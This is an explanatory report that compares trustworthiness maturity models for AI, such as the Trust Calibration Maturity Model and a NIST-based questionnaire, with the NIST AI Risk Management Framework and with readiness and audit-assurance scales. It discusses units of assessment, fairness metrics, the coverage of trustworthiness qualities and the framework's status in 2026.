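# Trustworthiness maturity models for AI, compared with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and other assessment scales

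## Trust, trustworthiness and the kinds of scale that rate them

A trustworthiness maturity model for artificial intelligence (AI) is a scale of ordered levels, each with its own criteria, on which an assessor rates an AI system or the evidence about it. The level should help people decide how far to rely on the system. Such models are fairly new. Older and broader instruments include government frameworks for managing risk, scales that engineers use to track how developed a technology is, and audits graded by depth. Most of these instruments apply to whole organisations or to technologies in general. The Trust Calibration Maturity Model (TCMM), developed by researchers at Sandia and Los Alamos, two US national laboratories, by contrast rates one system for one task.

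### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) uses a car navigation system to distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which people conflate in everyday speech. A driver may say that the device is good at finding the best route in rush hour, yet stay on the usual road when it suggests an exit. Trust is the driver's willingness to follow the suggestion, while trustworthiness depends on whether the suggested route would get the driver to work on time, on that road and at that hour. Either can change without the other. For example, a software update might improve the device overnight, while the driver still ignores it because of last month's traffic jam.

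Researchers define "trust" differently. Wisniewski and colleagues trace much of the confusion to two heavily cited definitions, one from 1995 that treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and one from 2004 that treats it as an attitude towards that party. People can hold the attitude without the willingness. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the TCMM, defines trust as willingness. That seems the right choice for rating AI systems, since harm and benefit come from what users do with the output. In this report, trust is a user's willingness to rely on a system's output, and trustworthiness is the degree to which the system deserves that reliance for a given purpose.

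Trust calibration means matching a user's trust in a system to the system's trustworthiness. Users over-trust a system when they rely on it more than it deserves, and under-trust it when they rely on it less. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* that both cause problems. Users who over-trust a system tend to stop supervising it, so they miss its errors. Users who under-trust it leave it unused, or watch it so closely that it saves them no work.

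Experience with a system does not reliably teach users how much to trust it. In some of the studies that Liebherr and colleagues survey, users lost more trust when a system became less reliable than they gained when it improved by a comparable amount, and false alarms reduced trust more than missed events did. A user who learns only from use may therefore misjudge how trustworthy the system is. This is one reason to have somebody else examine the system and publish a rating.

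How much people should rely on a system depends partly on what would happen without it, which a rating of the system leaves out. Wisniewski and colleagues compare two commutes. In the first, an accident has blocked every lane, and a state-of-the-art traffic-forecasting device proposes the next exit. A driver who stays put under-trusts the device. In the second, traffic is no worse than usual, the driver has left enough time, and an outdated device proposes a detour that may itself be full by the time the driver gets there. It makes sense to ignore the device, but even a driver who judges it accurately might follow it out of low confidence in their own sense of the roads.

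Stanton and Jensen (2021) argued in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* that meeting every technical requirement is not enough for a system to be widely adopted, because the user decides whether to trust it. The paper was a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which withdrew it in January 2023.

### Four kinds of instrument

Rating instruments for AI come from several older traditions, and a reader can use each kind to answer a different question.

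An organisation uses a risk framework to work out what to do. The result is a set of activities and the documents they produce, such as an inventory of AI systems, a test report or a plan for handling incidents. A prominent US example is NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework published in January 2023. It groups these activities under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and has no levels.

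A maturity model measures how far an organisation's practices have developed. An assessor compares current practice with written criteria and reports either a single level or a profile, which gives a separate level for each dimension (a quality such as transparency or security). *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents a maturity model based on the NIST framework. Evaluators score an organisation from 1 to 5 on statements about concrete actions, for instance that it regularly evaluates and documents bias in its AI systems. The organisation can then compare this year's scores with last year's, which a list of recommended activities does not allow.

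Readiness levels rate how far engineers have shown that a technology works, usually as a single number. On the nine-level scale that Mankins (1995) set out for NASA in *Technology Readiness Levels*, level 6 means that somebody has demonstrated a model or prototype in a relevant environment. The number does not measure how well the developer runs its organization. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, object that an AI model can pass such a demonstration and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose that military AI systems should also meet a minimum standard on five further criteria, including data quality.

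An assurance level rates how well something has been checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for how confident an auditor is in the conclusions of an audit, and proposes four levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. At the lowest level, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Unlike a high score on most scales, a high assurance level isn't necessarily good news for the company, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

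It is safer to classify a scale by what an assessor had to examine before awarding a level than by the scale's name. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) presents a "maturity" scale for AI agents, which are systems that act on their own to carry out a task. An agent moves up this scale mostly by passing benchmark tests, so the scale looks much like a set of readiness levels. The TCMM has levels and dimensions like other maturity models, but much of what matures on it is the evidence about a system.

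### Where the levels came from

The habit of rating by levels comes largely from software contracting and from space flight. In November 1986 the Software Engineering Institute, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the US Department of Defense, began developing a way for the federal government to assess its software contractors. The institute released a questionnaire in 1987 and the first full version of its Capability Maturity Model in 1991. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) revised the model in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*. Philip Crosby had already drawn up a five-stage grid for quality management in a 1979 book, and Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM had adapted it to software under the direction of Watts Humphrey. Humphrey brought the grid to the institute and added the concept of maturity levels. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey,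 Part 20*, he recalled starting from a list of 100 practices that good software teams should follow and arriving at five levels as a way to judge how well people were working.

An organisation at level 1 (Initial) improvises. At level 2 (Repeatable) it plans and tracks projects well enough to repeat earlier successes, and at level 3 (Defined) all its projects follow some version of one documented process. At level 4 (Managed) it measures that process and the quality of its products, and at level 5 (Optimizing) it uses the measurements to keep improving. Paulk and colleagues wrote that moving from level 1 to level 2 can take several years, and that each later step usually takes about two.

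They acknowledged that so few organisations had reached levels 4 and 5 that the institute had defined those levels by analogy with other industries and from the handful of software cases it could find. They also acknowledged that users too often mistook the questionnaire for the model, and that organisations at level 1 frequently produced software that worked, even if late and over budget. The level described how an organisation ran its projects, so a reader could not infer from it whether any particular product was good.

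NASA's scale began separately in 1974, when the agency's researcher Stan Sadin conceived a version with seven levels, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. NASA formally defined those levels in 1989, and a nine-level version followed in the 1990s and spread across industry. Each rating applies to a specific design of a technology. For example, the space shuttle's fuel cells were at level 9, the top. If an engineer had proposed a major improvement to them, the new design would have started at level 1 and the original would have stayed at level 9.

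### What receives the rating

Assessors of AI have more choices of what to rate than were available for either scale. They can rate an organisation, a model, a released product, or a system in use for one task. The thing being rated is the unit of assessment, and a rating of one unit does not carry over to another. For example, a company with excellent procedures can ship a poor product, and a model that does well on general tests can do badly at a specialised job.

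Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a partial or simplified unit as enough to judge the whole, for example by testing one component in isolation. They propose widening the unit to include the company's computing hardware, its governance and the systems it uses only internally. McGregor and colleagues narrow the unit instead, arguing that nobody can make claims about an agent's reliability without first listing the tasks and contexts it supports. Sean McGregor is an author of both works, and the two positions can be reconciled because a regulator may worry about everything a company does, while a buyer mostly wants to know about one job.

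To pin down that one job, Steinmetz and colleagues distinguish three tasks:

- A **system task** is something the AI system can do in general. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can summarise documents, suggest ideas and answer questions.
- A **target task** is the specific use that the assessor rates, such as answering questions on nuclear science.
- A **user task** is the job that the person is trying to finish with the system's help. In their example, an analyst is going through reports to judge whether they point to a breach of nonproliferation agreements.

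Success at one of these may not carry over to another. The chatbot might answer general science questions well and nuclear ones badly. Or it might get the nuclear questions right and still be of little use to the analyst, who may really need help deciding which reports to believe. Steinmetz and colleagues point out that many general performance measures rest on an unspoken assumption that good results will transfer to the target task and then help with the user task. The amount of evidence needed also depends on who is asking. A curious student could reasonably rely on the same chatbot's answer to the same question with far less evidence, because the stakes are lower.

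The main instruments differ in the unit they apply to, in what they cover and in who does the rating.

| Instrument | Unit of assessment | Dimensions | Levels | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0, from NIST | An organisation's management of AI risk | Four functions; seven characteristics of trustworthy AI | None | None for an overall rating |
| AI risk management maturity model, from Dotan and colleagues | An organisation, or each of its AI systems | 9 topics, divided into 60 statements | Scores from 1 to 5 | Any evaluator with the questionnaire |
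| Technology readiness levels, in the version by Mankins | One technology | One | 9 | Not specified |
| AI Readiness Framework, from Browne and Bailey | The AI in a military system | 5 criteria | A minimum standard for each criterion | Commanders and acquisition staff |
| AI Assurance Levels, from Brundage and colleagues | An audit of a frontier AI company or one of its systems | 4 categories of risk | 4 | Independent auditors |
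| Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, from McGregor and colleagues | One agent product for one task | Principles such as keeping to set boundaries and resisting attack | 6 (R0 to R5) | The benchmarking consortium MLCommons and its partners |
| TCMM, from Steinmetz and colleagues | One system for one target task | 5 | 4 | An expert who knows the system |

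## What the NIST AI RMF asks for, and why it gives no score

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress directed NIST to write a risk framework for AI. NIST held three workshops, took comments on two drafts and released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023. The framework is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, from a laboratory that trains models to a bank that buys a chatbot. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The framework sets out what an organisation should do to find and manage these risks.

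### The four functions

NIST divides this work into four functions, then into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is usually a sentence or two describing something that should be true of the organisation or its system once the work is done.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories | One subcategory, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and responsibilities for all its AI work | 6 | 19 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (2.3) |
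| Map | Works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 | The organisation specifies the scope of the application (3.3) |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the system | 4 | 22 | It documents its test sets, metrics and tools (2.1) |
| Manage | Decides whether to proceed and how to treat each risk | 4 | 13 | It can deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use (2.4) |

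Suppose a company wants an AI system to rank job applicants. Under Govern, the company adds the system to an inventory and decides who is responsible for it. Under Map, it records the system's purpose, its users, the laws that apply and the people it could harm, and estimates how likely and how large each impact is. This should be enough to decide initially whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests the system in conditions close to real use, with help from people who did not build it. Under Manage, it ranks the risks and decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each serious one. It also considers whether a method without AI would work, and records the remaining risks to the people who will use the system.

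NIST states that these actions are not a checklist. It expects most organisations to start with Govern and then move to Map, but they may take the functions in any order and select only some of the subcategories.

### One subcategory in practice

Under Measure 2.11, an organisation evaluates the fairness and bias issues it identified under Map and documents the results. This instruction is too brief to act on, so NIST gives more detail in the Playbook, an online companion to the framework. Its *Measure* chapter lists two dozen suggested actions for this subcategory and questions for the organisation to answer in its records.

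NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias, all of which can occur without anyone being prejudiced. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society, for example a company's long habit of hiring mostly men. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative data. Human-cognitive bias comes from how people interpret the output, as when a recruiter treats a high rank as an objective fact.

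Following the Playbook, the company would start by listing types of harm. The system might deny jobs to members of some group or work less well on their applications. The company would then decide which groups to compare, including overlapping ones such as older women, and look for inputs that could stand in for group membership. The Playbook's examples are credit scores and ZIP codes.

Next the company measures the harms, and the result depends on which metric it chooses. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and the system shortlists 30 of the men and 24 of the women. Demographic parity compares these two rates, and the gap is 6 percentage points. Equal opportunity compares the rates among qualified applicants only. If 40 of the men and 30 of the women were qualified, and the system shortlisted 24 of those men and 18 of those women, the rate is 60% for both groups and there is no gap.

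The Playbook includes both metrics and recommends adding custom ones developed with the affected communities. NIST lets the company decide which metrics to use, how large a gap to accept, and what to do if the gap exceeds that limit. It suggests basing the limit on the company's own policies and business requirements, the law, and ethical standards.

The resulting report, perhaps a few pages long, would list the harms and groups the company considered, the rates for each group, the limit it chose and why, any corrections to the data or the model, and the date of the next check. A second company could accept a gap of 15 points, document its reasons and also claim to have carried out Measure 2.11. Nothing in the framework would prevent this, though employment law might.

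### The seven characteristics and the trade-offs between them

Fairness is one of seven characteristics that NIST attributes to trustworthy AI systems:

- Valid and reliable: the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and continues to do so over time.
- Safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them.
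- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and somebody answers for the outcomes.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached an output and what that output means for their purpose.
- Privacy-enhanced: its design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over information about themselves.
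- Fair, with harmful bias managed: its developers and users have dealt with harmful bias and discrimination, although a system with little measurable bias can still be unfair, for instance if people with disabilities cannot use it.

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness, and accountability and transparency as relevant to all the other characteristics. Transparency doesn't guarantee that a system is accurate or secure, but without it outsiders will struggle to check.

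Improving one characteristic can make another worse. NIST notes that an organisation may have to choose between a more accurate system and one that is easier to interpret, and that techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which then affects decisions about fairness. Measurement can show how large a trade-off is, but which side to favour depends on what the people involved value, so NIST asks only that organisations resolve trade-offs openly and be able to justify the result.

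This makes it hard to turn the seven characteristics into a score. NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which, taken literally, would let an assessor rate a system by its lowest mark. NIST adds in the same passage that the seven rarely all apply in every setting and that some matter more than others in a given case, so the assessor would still need to know which characteristics count for the system. NIST gives no general rule for deciding that.

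Some subcategories are also stricter than others. Under Measure 2.5 and 2.6, the organisation should demonstrate that the system is valid, reliable and safe. For security, privacy and fairness, it need only evaluate or examine the issue and document what it found. An organisation could therefore satisfy the wording of Measure 2.11, which covers fairness, even if it found and documented that its system is unfair.

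### Profiles

NIST wrote the framework to apply to any sector and any use. Organisations adapt it through profiles, which are different from a maturity model's profile of levels. A use-case profile applies the functions and subcategories to one setting, such as hiring or fair housing. A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity that many sectors share.

The best-known cross-sectoral profile covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST released it on 26 July 2024. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, the profile can help organisations identify the risks unique to generative AI, and it proposes actions to manage them. It covers twelve risks, including "confabulation", where a system confidently presents false statements as fact. The suggested actions are listed under the framework's existing subcategories, so a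 company that already uses the AI RMF can add them to its existing work. The profile's advice is more specific than the framework's, but like the framework it has no levels.

An organisation can also write a Current Profile, which describes how it manages AI risk today, and a Target Profile, which describes the outcomes it wants. It then plans how to close the gaps between them. Comparing the two is the closest the framework comes to measuring progress, but the organisation sets its own target, and NIST prescribes no template for the profiles. A firm with modest aims may have no gaps while a more careful firm with higher aims has twenty, so a buyer could not use their profiles to compare the firms.

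### No levels and no risk tolerance

Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and tells organisations to look first to the laws, regulations and professional rules of their own sector. If there are none, they should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. The one broad limit is that if a system presents unacceptable risks, for example because severe harm is already occurring, the organisation should stop development and deployment until it can manage them. Otherwise, even Measure 2.6, which requires a system to be safe, refers to the organisation's own tolerance.

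Sector regulators can supply some of what NIST leaves out. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI (OCC, 2026). The framework includes illustrative definitions of risk tiers for AI systems and agents.

There is a good case for NIST's decision not to give a score. From the start, NIST wanted the framework to be voluntary, non-prescriptive, independent of any particular body of law and applicable to any AI technology. A level of error that is harmless in a film recommender could kill someone in a hospital, so a single threshold would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Small firms have fewer resources than large ones and might ignore a framework that placed them at the bottom of a scale. A score would also look more precise than it was. NIST acknowledged in 2023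 that experts did not agree on how to measure AI risk and trustworthiness, and that people can oversimplify metrics or game them.

Critics complain that nobody can tell from the framework how well an organisation or a system is doing. About half of its 72 subcategories include a request to document something, and none contains a numerical threshold. Organisations may choose among the subcategories, so a company that says it follows the AI RMF could have done nearly everything in it or very little. In 2023, NIST left the evaluation of the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure improvements in trustworthiness, to future work with the AI community. Others, including Dotan and colleagues with their questionnaire, have tried to fill part of the gap.

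These arguments are better reasons for not setting a risk tolerance than for not defining levels. NIST could hardly decide how much risk a hospital should accept, but it could have graded how thoroughly an organisation manages risk. Its Cybersecurity Framework already does something similar with four tiers (Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive). An organisation in the first tier deals with risks case by case, mostly after something has happened, while one in the fourth keeps adjusting its practices in response to past incidents and signs of new threats. Organisations choose the tier that suits them, so a framework can have tiers and still be voluntary and allow for different risk tolerances.

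Even these tiers do not amount to a score. In the 2018 edition of the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST wrote that they do not represent maturity levels, and it encouraged organisations to move up only where the benefits justified the cost. Similar tiers for AI would help a board of directors see whether the company manages risk haphazardly, but would be much less useful to the recruiter deciding whether to believe today's ranking of applicants.

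### Where the framework stands in late 2026

Version 1.0 still appears to be the current text as of early December 2026. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST was still describing that work as in progress in the summer of 2026. It plans to update the Playbook after the revision.

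Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, is the most obvious candidate for deletion. Map 1.2, on the demographic diversity of the people who establish a system's context, may go too. The other two topics have little presence in version 1.0, which covers environmental impact but does not discuss climate change by name. The fate of Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, is less clear because the instruction, as NIST reports it, mentions neither. The three ordered deletions would not add levels or a risk tolerance to the framework.

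NIST has started work on a new profile for critical infrastructure, where operators increasingly use AI in industrial control systems as well as in ordinary computing. Sheh and Stanley (2026) outlined the profile in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note that NIST released on 7 April, but the profile itself has not yet been published. The similarly named Cyber AI Profile, which NIST (2025) opened for comment that December, belongs to the Cybersecurity Framework.

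On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. By the next day, NIST had started replacing "AI" with "SI" on its website, though it still listed a contact address for the "AI RMF Team". Newer US government documents on "SI" therefore often concern the same systems as older ones on "AI".

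NIST has done its recent work on agents outside the AI RMF. In October 2026, it and two other US agencies released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while organisations train and evaluate highly capable agents, as gHale (2026) reported in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. Organisations can use both documents alongside the framework, but neither is a profile of it.

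NIST grades AI models in programmes separate from the AI RMF. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes one that started in July and uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. NIST also sought comments until 6 October on TEVV-Athlon, a general framework for evaluating AI systems (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). An earlier programme, ARIA, examines how systems perform in realistic use.

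## Which qualities the frameworks cover and which they leave out

NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI are one list among many. Organisations have produced more than 80 frameworks for ethical or trustworthy AI since 2016, according to *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (2026). The lists overlap a lot, but an assessor who follows one of them has little reason to look for a quality it omits, so a system can get a good rating and still have a serious fault.

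### How a list comes about

Some authors derive their qualities from principles. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI based its 2019 ethics guidelines on four principles, which it turned into seven requirements. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the four principles as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Other authors survey existing frameworks and merge qualities that seem similar, as Steinmetz and colleagues did for the TCMM.

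MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, also drew on existing frameworks, including NIST's, for *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025). It has 11 categories and 66 specific needs, while the TCMM has five dimensions. A team planning a year of tests can work through 66 needs, but an analyst deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's answer probably can't.

A framework's list of qualities also depends on whose interests its writers consider. ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international standard vocabulary, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) notes in its summary of the standard that the characteristics that matter depend on the system and its context. Stakeholders can include people who never use the system, such as the applicants ranked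 by a hiring system.

### The Fraunhofer catalog

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sets out one of the most detailed assessment procedures. The group, most of whom worked at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, published the German original in 2021. This "AI Assessment Catalog" is for developers who want to build trustworthy applications and for auditors who examine them. Each assessment covers a single AI application in its intended setting.

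The catalog has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Poretschkin and colleagues divide these into risk areas. Reliability, for example, has five:

- reliability in standard cases
- robustness
- catching errors at the level of the model
- estimating uncertainty
- "control of dynamics", which concerns changes once the application is in use

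Control of dynamics also appears under fairness and transparency. For example, a hiring system that treats men and women equally at launch may stop doing so when the mix of applicants changes.

An assessor of that hiring system would begin with a profile of what the system does, where the company will use it and how its parts fit together. The assessor would then work out how much protection the people concerned need on each dimension. Fairness would need close attention here but would matter much less for a system that inspects car bodies for defects, a contrast that Poretschkin and colleagues draw.

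Next, the assessor analyses the risks in each risk area, sets objectives, and chooses criteria for deciding whether the system meets them. One criterion might be that the shortlisting rates for qualified men and qualified women differ by no more than five percentage points. The developer documents the measures it has taken in the data, the AI component, the surrounding software and procedures, and day-to-day operation. The assessor compares these measures with the criteria and writes an overall assessment of the risk area. The assessor then summarises each dimension and finally assesses all six together, and can deal with conflicts between them at that stage.

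The catalog is more demanding than NIST's subcategory on fairness, under which a company can document a large gap and do nothing more. Someone has to argue from the evidence that the system meets its objectives, and a second assessor can check the argument. This is also far more work, since even uncertainty estimation, one risk area among many, has its own objectives, criteria, measures and overall assessment.

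### The EU's self-assessment list

The EU expert group published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) in 2020. It is a set of questions, grouped under the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines, that an organisation answers about its own AI system. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) lists the requirements as accountability, transparency, human agency and oversight, privacy and data governance, diversity and fairness, technical robustness and safety, and the well-being of society.

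NIST's seven characteristics do not include human oversight or societal well-being, although other parts of its framework partly cover both. NIST and the EU guidelines also define some terms differently. In the EU guidelines, robustness is one of three broad elements of trustworthy AI, alongside being lawful and ethical, while NIST treats it as one aspect of being valid and reliable. Comparing two assessments therefore requires checking their definitions as well as their headings.

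### Merging twelve trust models into five dimensions

Steinmetz and colleagues surveyed twelve published models of trust. Some, such as the EU guidelines, set out the qualities a system should have, while others, such as a 2011 meta-analysis of trust between humans and robots, cover what leads people to trust a machine. The survey therefore mixes components of trustworthiness with influences on trust.

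The twelve models yielded 34 factors. Reliability and transparency were the most common, with seven models each. Steinmetz and colleagues placed 28 of the factors under five dimensions (the numbers in brackets show how many models included a factor):

- **Performance characterization:** reliability (7), accuracy (4), consistency (4), performance (4), competency (3), integrity (3) and five others.
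- **Bias and robustness quantification:** reliability (7), context (5), performance (4), resilience (3), robustness (3), fairness (2) and three others.
- **Transparency:** transparency (7), consistency (4), explainability (4), predictability (4), auditability (3) and variability (1).
- **Safety and security:** accountability (4), privacy (4), risk (4), security (4), safety (3) and four others.
- **Usability:** transparency (7), consistency (4), usability (4) and acceptability (1).

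They wanted a list that a team could explain to non-experts in a one-hour meeting. Some of the merging is easy to accept, since "dependability" and "reliability" mean nearly the same thing. But they also combined two pairs of factors that they regarded as distinct, bias with robustness because the two play similar roles in determining trust, and safety with security because both involve protection against threats.

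Eight of the 28 factors appear under more than one dimension, and consistency appears under three. A chatbot that answers the same question differently each time could therefore lose marks for performance, transparency and usability. Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions are not independent.

Merging also makes some qualities hard to see. The TCMM puts fairness under bias and robustness, which share one level, so a recruiter cannot tell from the rating whether the assessor looked for discrimination against women or only checked how well the system handles unusual CVs. A high level also does not mean that the bias is small, because the TCMM rates how well somebody has measured the bias and explained it to the user.

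Accountability is almost absent. It falls under safety and security, where the criteria cover guardrails against misuse, resistance to attack, confidentiality and the sources of training data. None of them requires a named person or organisation to answer for a bad outcome. Privacy is in the same dimension, mainly as confidentiality of user inputs and system replies. Accountability, privacy and usability each appeared in four of the twelve models, but only usability got its own dimension, so the dimensions were not chosen by frequency alone.

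Six factors did not fit anywhere: reputation (3), situation (3), suitability (2), sustainability (2), assurance (1) and maintainability (1). Leaving out reputation seems right, because it can change how much people trust a system without changing how much trust the system deserves. Steinmetz and colleagues include it in a wider diagram of what shapes trust. The assessor partly accounts for situation and suitability when specifying the target task, but sustainability is left out entirely.

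### The lists side by side

The table shows the heading under which each framework covers a quality. A dash means no heading clearly covers the quality, though the full text may mention it.

| Quality | NIST AI RMF | ALTAI | Fraunhofer catalog | TCMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety | Reliability | Performance characterization |
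| Robustness | Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety | Reliability | Bias and robustness quantification |
| Uncertainty about performance | – | – | Reliability | Performance characterization |
| Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity and fairness | Fairness | Bias and robustness quantification |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency |
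| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | Transparency (auditability only) | Safety and security |
| Safety | Safe | Technical robustness and safety | Safety and security | Safety and security |
| Security | Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety | Safety and security | Safety and security |
| Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance | Data protection | Safety and security |
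| Human control | – | Human agency and oversight | Autonomy and control | – |
| Usability | – | – | – | Usability |
| Effects on society | – | Societal well-being | – | – |

### Which qualities have metrics

A framework can name a quality that assessors have few ways to measure. *A Landscape of Trustworthy AI Frameworks and Metrics* (Hatcher, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026) reviews peer-reviewed publications from 2020 to 2025. It identifies 8 frameworks, which often use different vocabularies, and sorts 138 metrics from the literature under NIST's seven characteristics.

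NIST also keeps an online list of metrics and test methods, without endorsing any of them, and labels each entry with the characteristics it helps to measure. An entry can have several labels. Among the first 120 entries in alphabetical order, as of late November 2026, 53 had the label "valid and reliable" and 40 had "secure and resilient". There were 23 for explainability, 22 for fairness and 20 for privacy. Safety had only 15, and accountability and transparency together had 14. (Another 27 had the label "accurate and bias-managed", which is not one of the seven characteristics in the 2023 framework.)

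These counts reflect what is easy to measure more than what matters. For instance, three of the security metrics are different ways of calculating how much an attacker has altered an input. Five of the 15 safety entries measure how often a language model complies with prompts or refuses them, which would be little help in judging whether a hospital system endangers patients.

The shortage is worst for accountability and transparency. Seven of the 14 entries are statistics for how closely human annotators agree when they label data, and four more are general methods, such as interviews, that are listed under every quality. One of the remaining three is a survey of users' confidence in a system's output, which measures trust rather than trustworthiness.

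### Usability, uncertainty and people who are not users

Of the four frameworks in the table, only the TCMM has a dimension for usability. Usability matters because a correct warning does no good if the user can't find it on the screen. The argument for leaving it out is that a pleasant interface can make people trust a poor system more. Steinmetz and colleagues use a standard definition of usability that includes users' satisfaction, which a pleasant interface could raise, but it also covers whether users achieve their goals and how efficiently they do so.

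*Letting Go of the Numbers* (2024) points out that an accuracy score reveals little about whether a system fits its users' needs, and that developers typically make little effort to measure whether people find a system helpful. On balance, an instrument for calibrating trust should include usability, provided the assessor watches people do the task and doesn't just ask whether they liked the system.

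Uncertainty about performance can concern a test result or an individual answer. If a chatbot answers 90 out of 100 test questions correctly, its accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. A system with well-calibrated confidence estimates is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, which helps users decide how much to rely on each answer.

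Poretschkin and colleagues treat uncertainty estimation as a separate risk area, and the European Defence Agency includes the quality of confidence estimates in its reliability metrics. Steinmetz and colleagues require at least one relevant measure of uncertainty for the top two levels of performance characterization. Without this requirement, people could trust a system too much because of a single accuracy figure from a small test.

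The TCMM is weakest in covering people who are affected by a system but don't use it, because its dimensions mostly follow from what the user needs to know. If the chatbot in the nuclear example misleads the nonproliferation analyst, an innocent plant operator may be accused. The operator has no say in the chatbot's rating and may never see it.

The other frameworks give more attention to the people a system affects. NIST asks organisations to estimate a system's impacts on the people it could harm, and the EU expert group made societal well-being a requirement. Poretschkin and colleagues include transparency towards affected persons as well as users, so the assessment would cover a rejected applicant's access to information.

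Metrics are again scarce. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues) observes that researchers often focus on technical attributes such as accuracy and robustness, and overlook how a system interacts with society. The methods in NIST's list best suited to finding harm to outsiders are broad ones, such as impact assessments, field pilots and complaint analysis. These take longer than a benchmark and rarely produce a single number, so they are hard to fit into a scale of levels.

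## Maturity models that rate an organisation

Assessors use maturity models to rate an organisation's policies, routines and records, usually across everything it does with AI. They can therefore check what the organisation does about a quality such as accountability even if nobody has a good metric for it.

Dotan and colleagues built their model because companies were doing much less about AI risk than they promised. They cite figures for 2022, when 76% of large companies reported making commitments on AI ethics, employing specialists in it or publishing ideas about it. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. To measure this gap, they turned the subcategories of the NIST AI RMF into a scored questionnaire. They also considered the EU's AI Act, but many of its requirements apply only to high-risk systems.

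### The questionnaire and its scoring rule

Each statement in the questionnaire describes something a company does, such as "We document" or "We monitor", so an evaluator can look for proof. A claim like "Our AI systems are fair" would be too general. Dotan and colleagues count 60 statements, although their published list has 59. The statements fall into nine topics and three stages of a system's life:

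- Planning and design: mapping impacts, documenting requirements, and culture.
- Data collection and model building: measuring risk, transparency, planning the response to risks, and mitigating them.
- Deployment: checks before release, and monitoring.

An evaluator skips the statements for stages that a system has not reached. In the most detailed assessment, the evaluator scores every remaining statement for each AI system. In the quickest assessment, the evaluator scores only the sentences that sum up the topics, once for the whole organisation.

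For each statement, the evaluator gives a judgement of low, medium or high on three metrics:

- **Coverage** is how much of the relevant NIST guidance the company follows. A company that measures security risks but not fairness risks would lose marks here.
- **Robustness** is how solidly the company does the work, and has nothing to do with how well a system handles unusual inputs. Dotan and colleagues drew six ideals from the tiers that NIST uses for cybersecurity and privacy. The work should be regular, follow company-wide policies, have trained staff and enough resources, adapt to change, and involve senior management and the main business units.
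- **Input diversity** is how far different people inside and outside the company contribute. NIST's tiers give little attention to this, but Dotan and colleagues added it because AI systems often affect large numbers of people.

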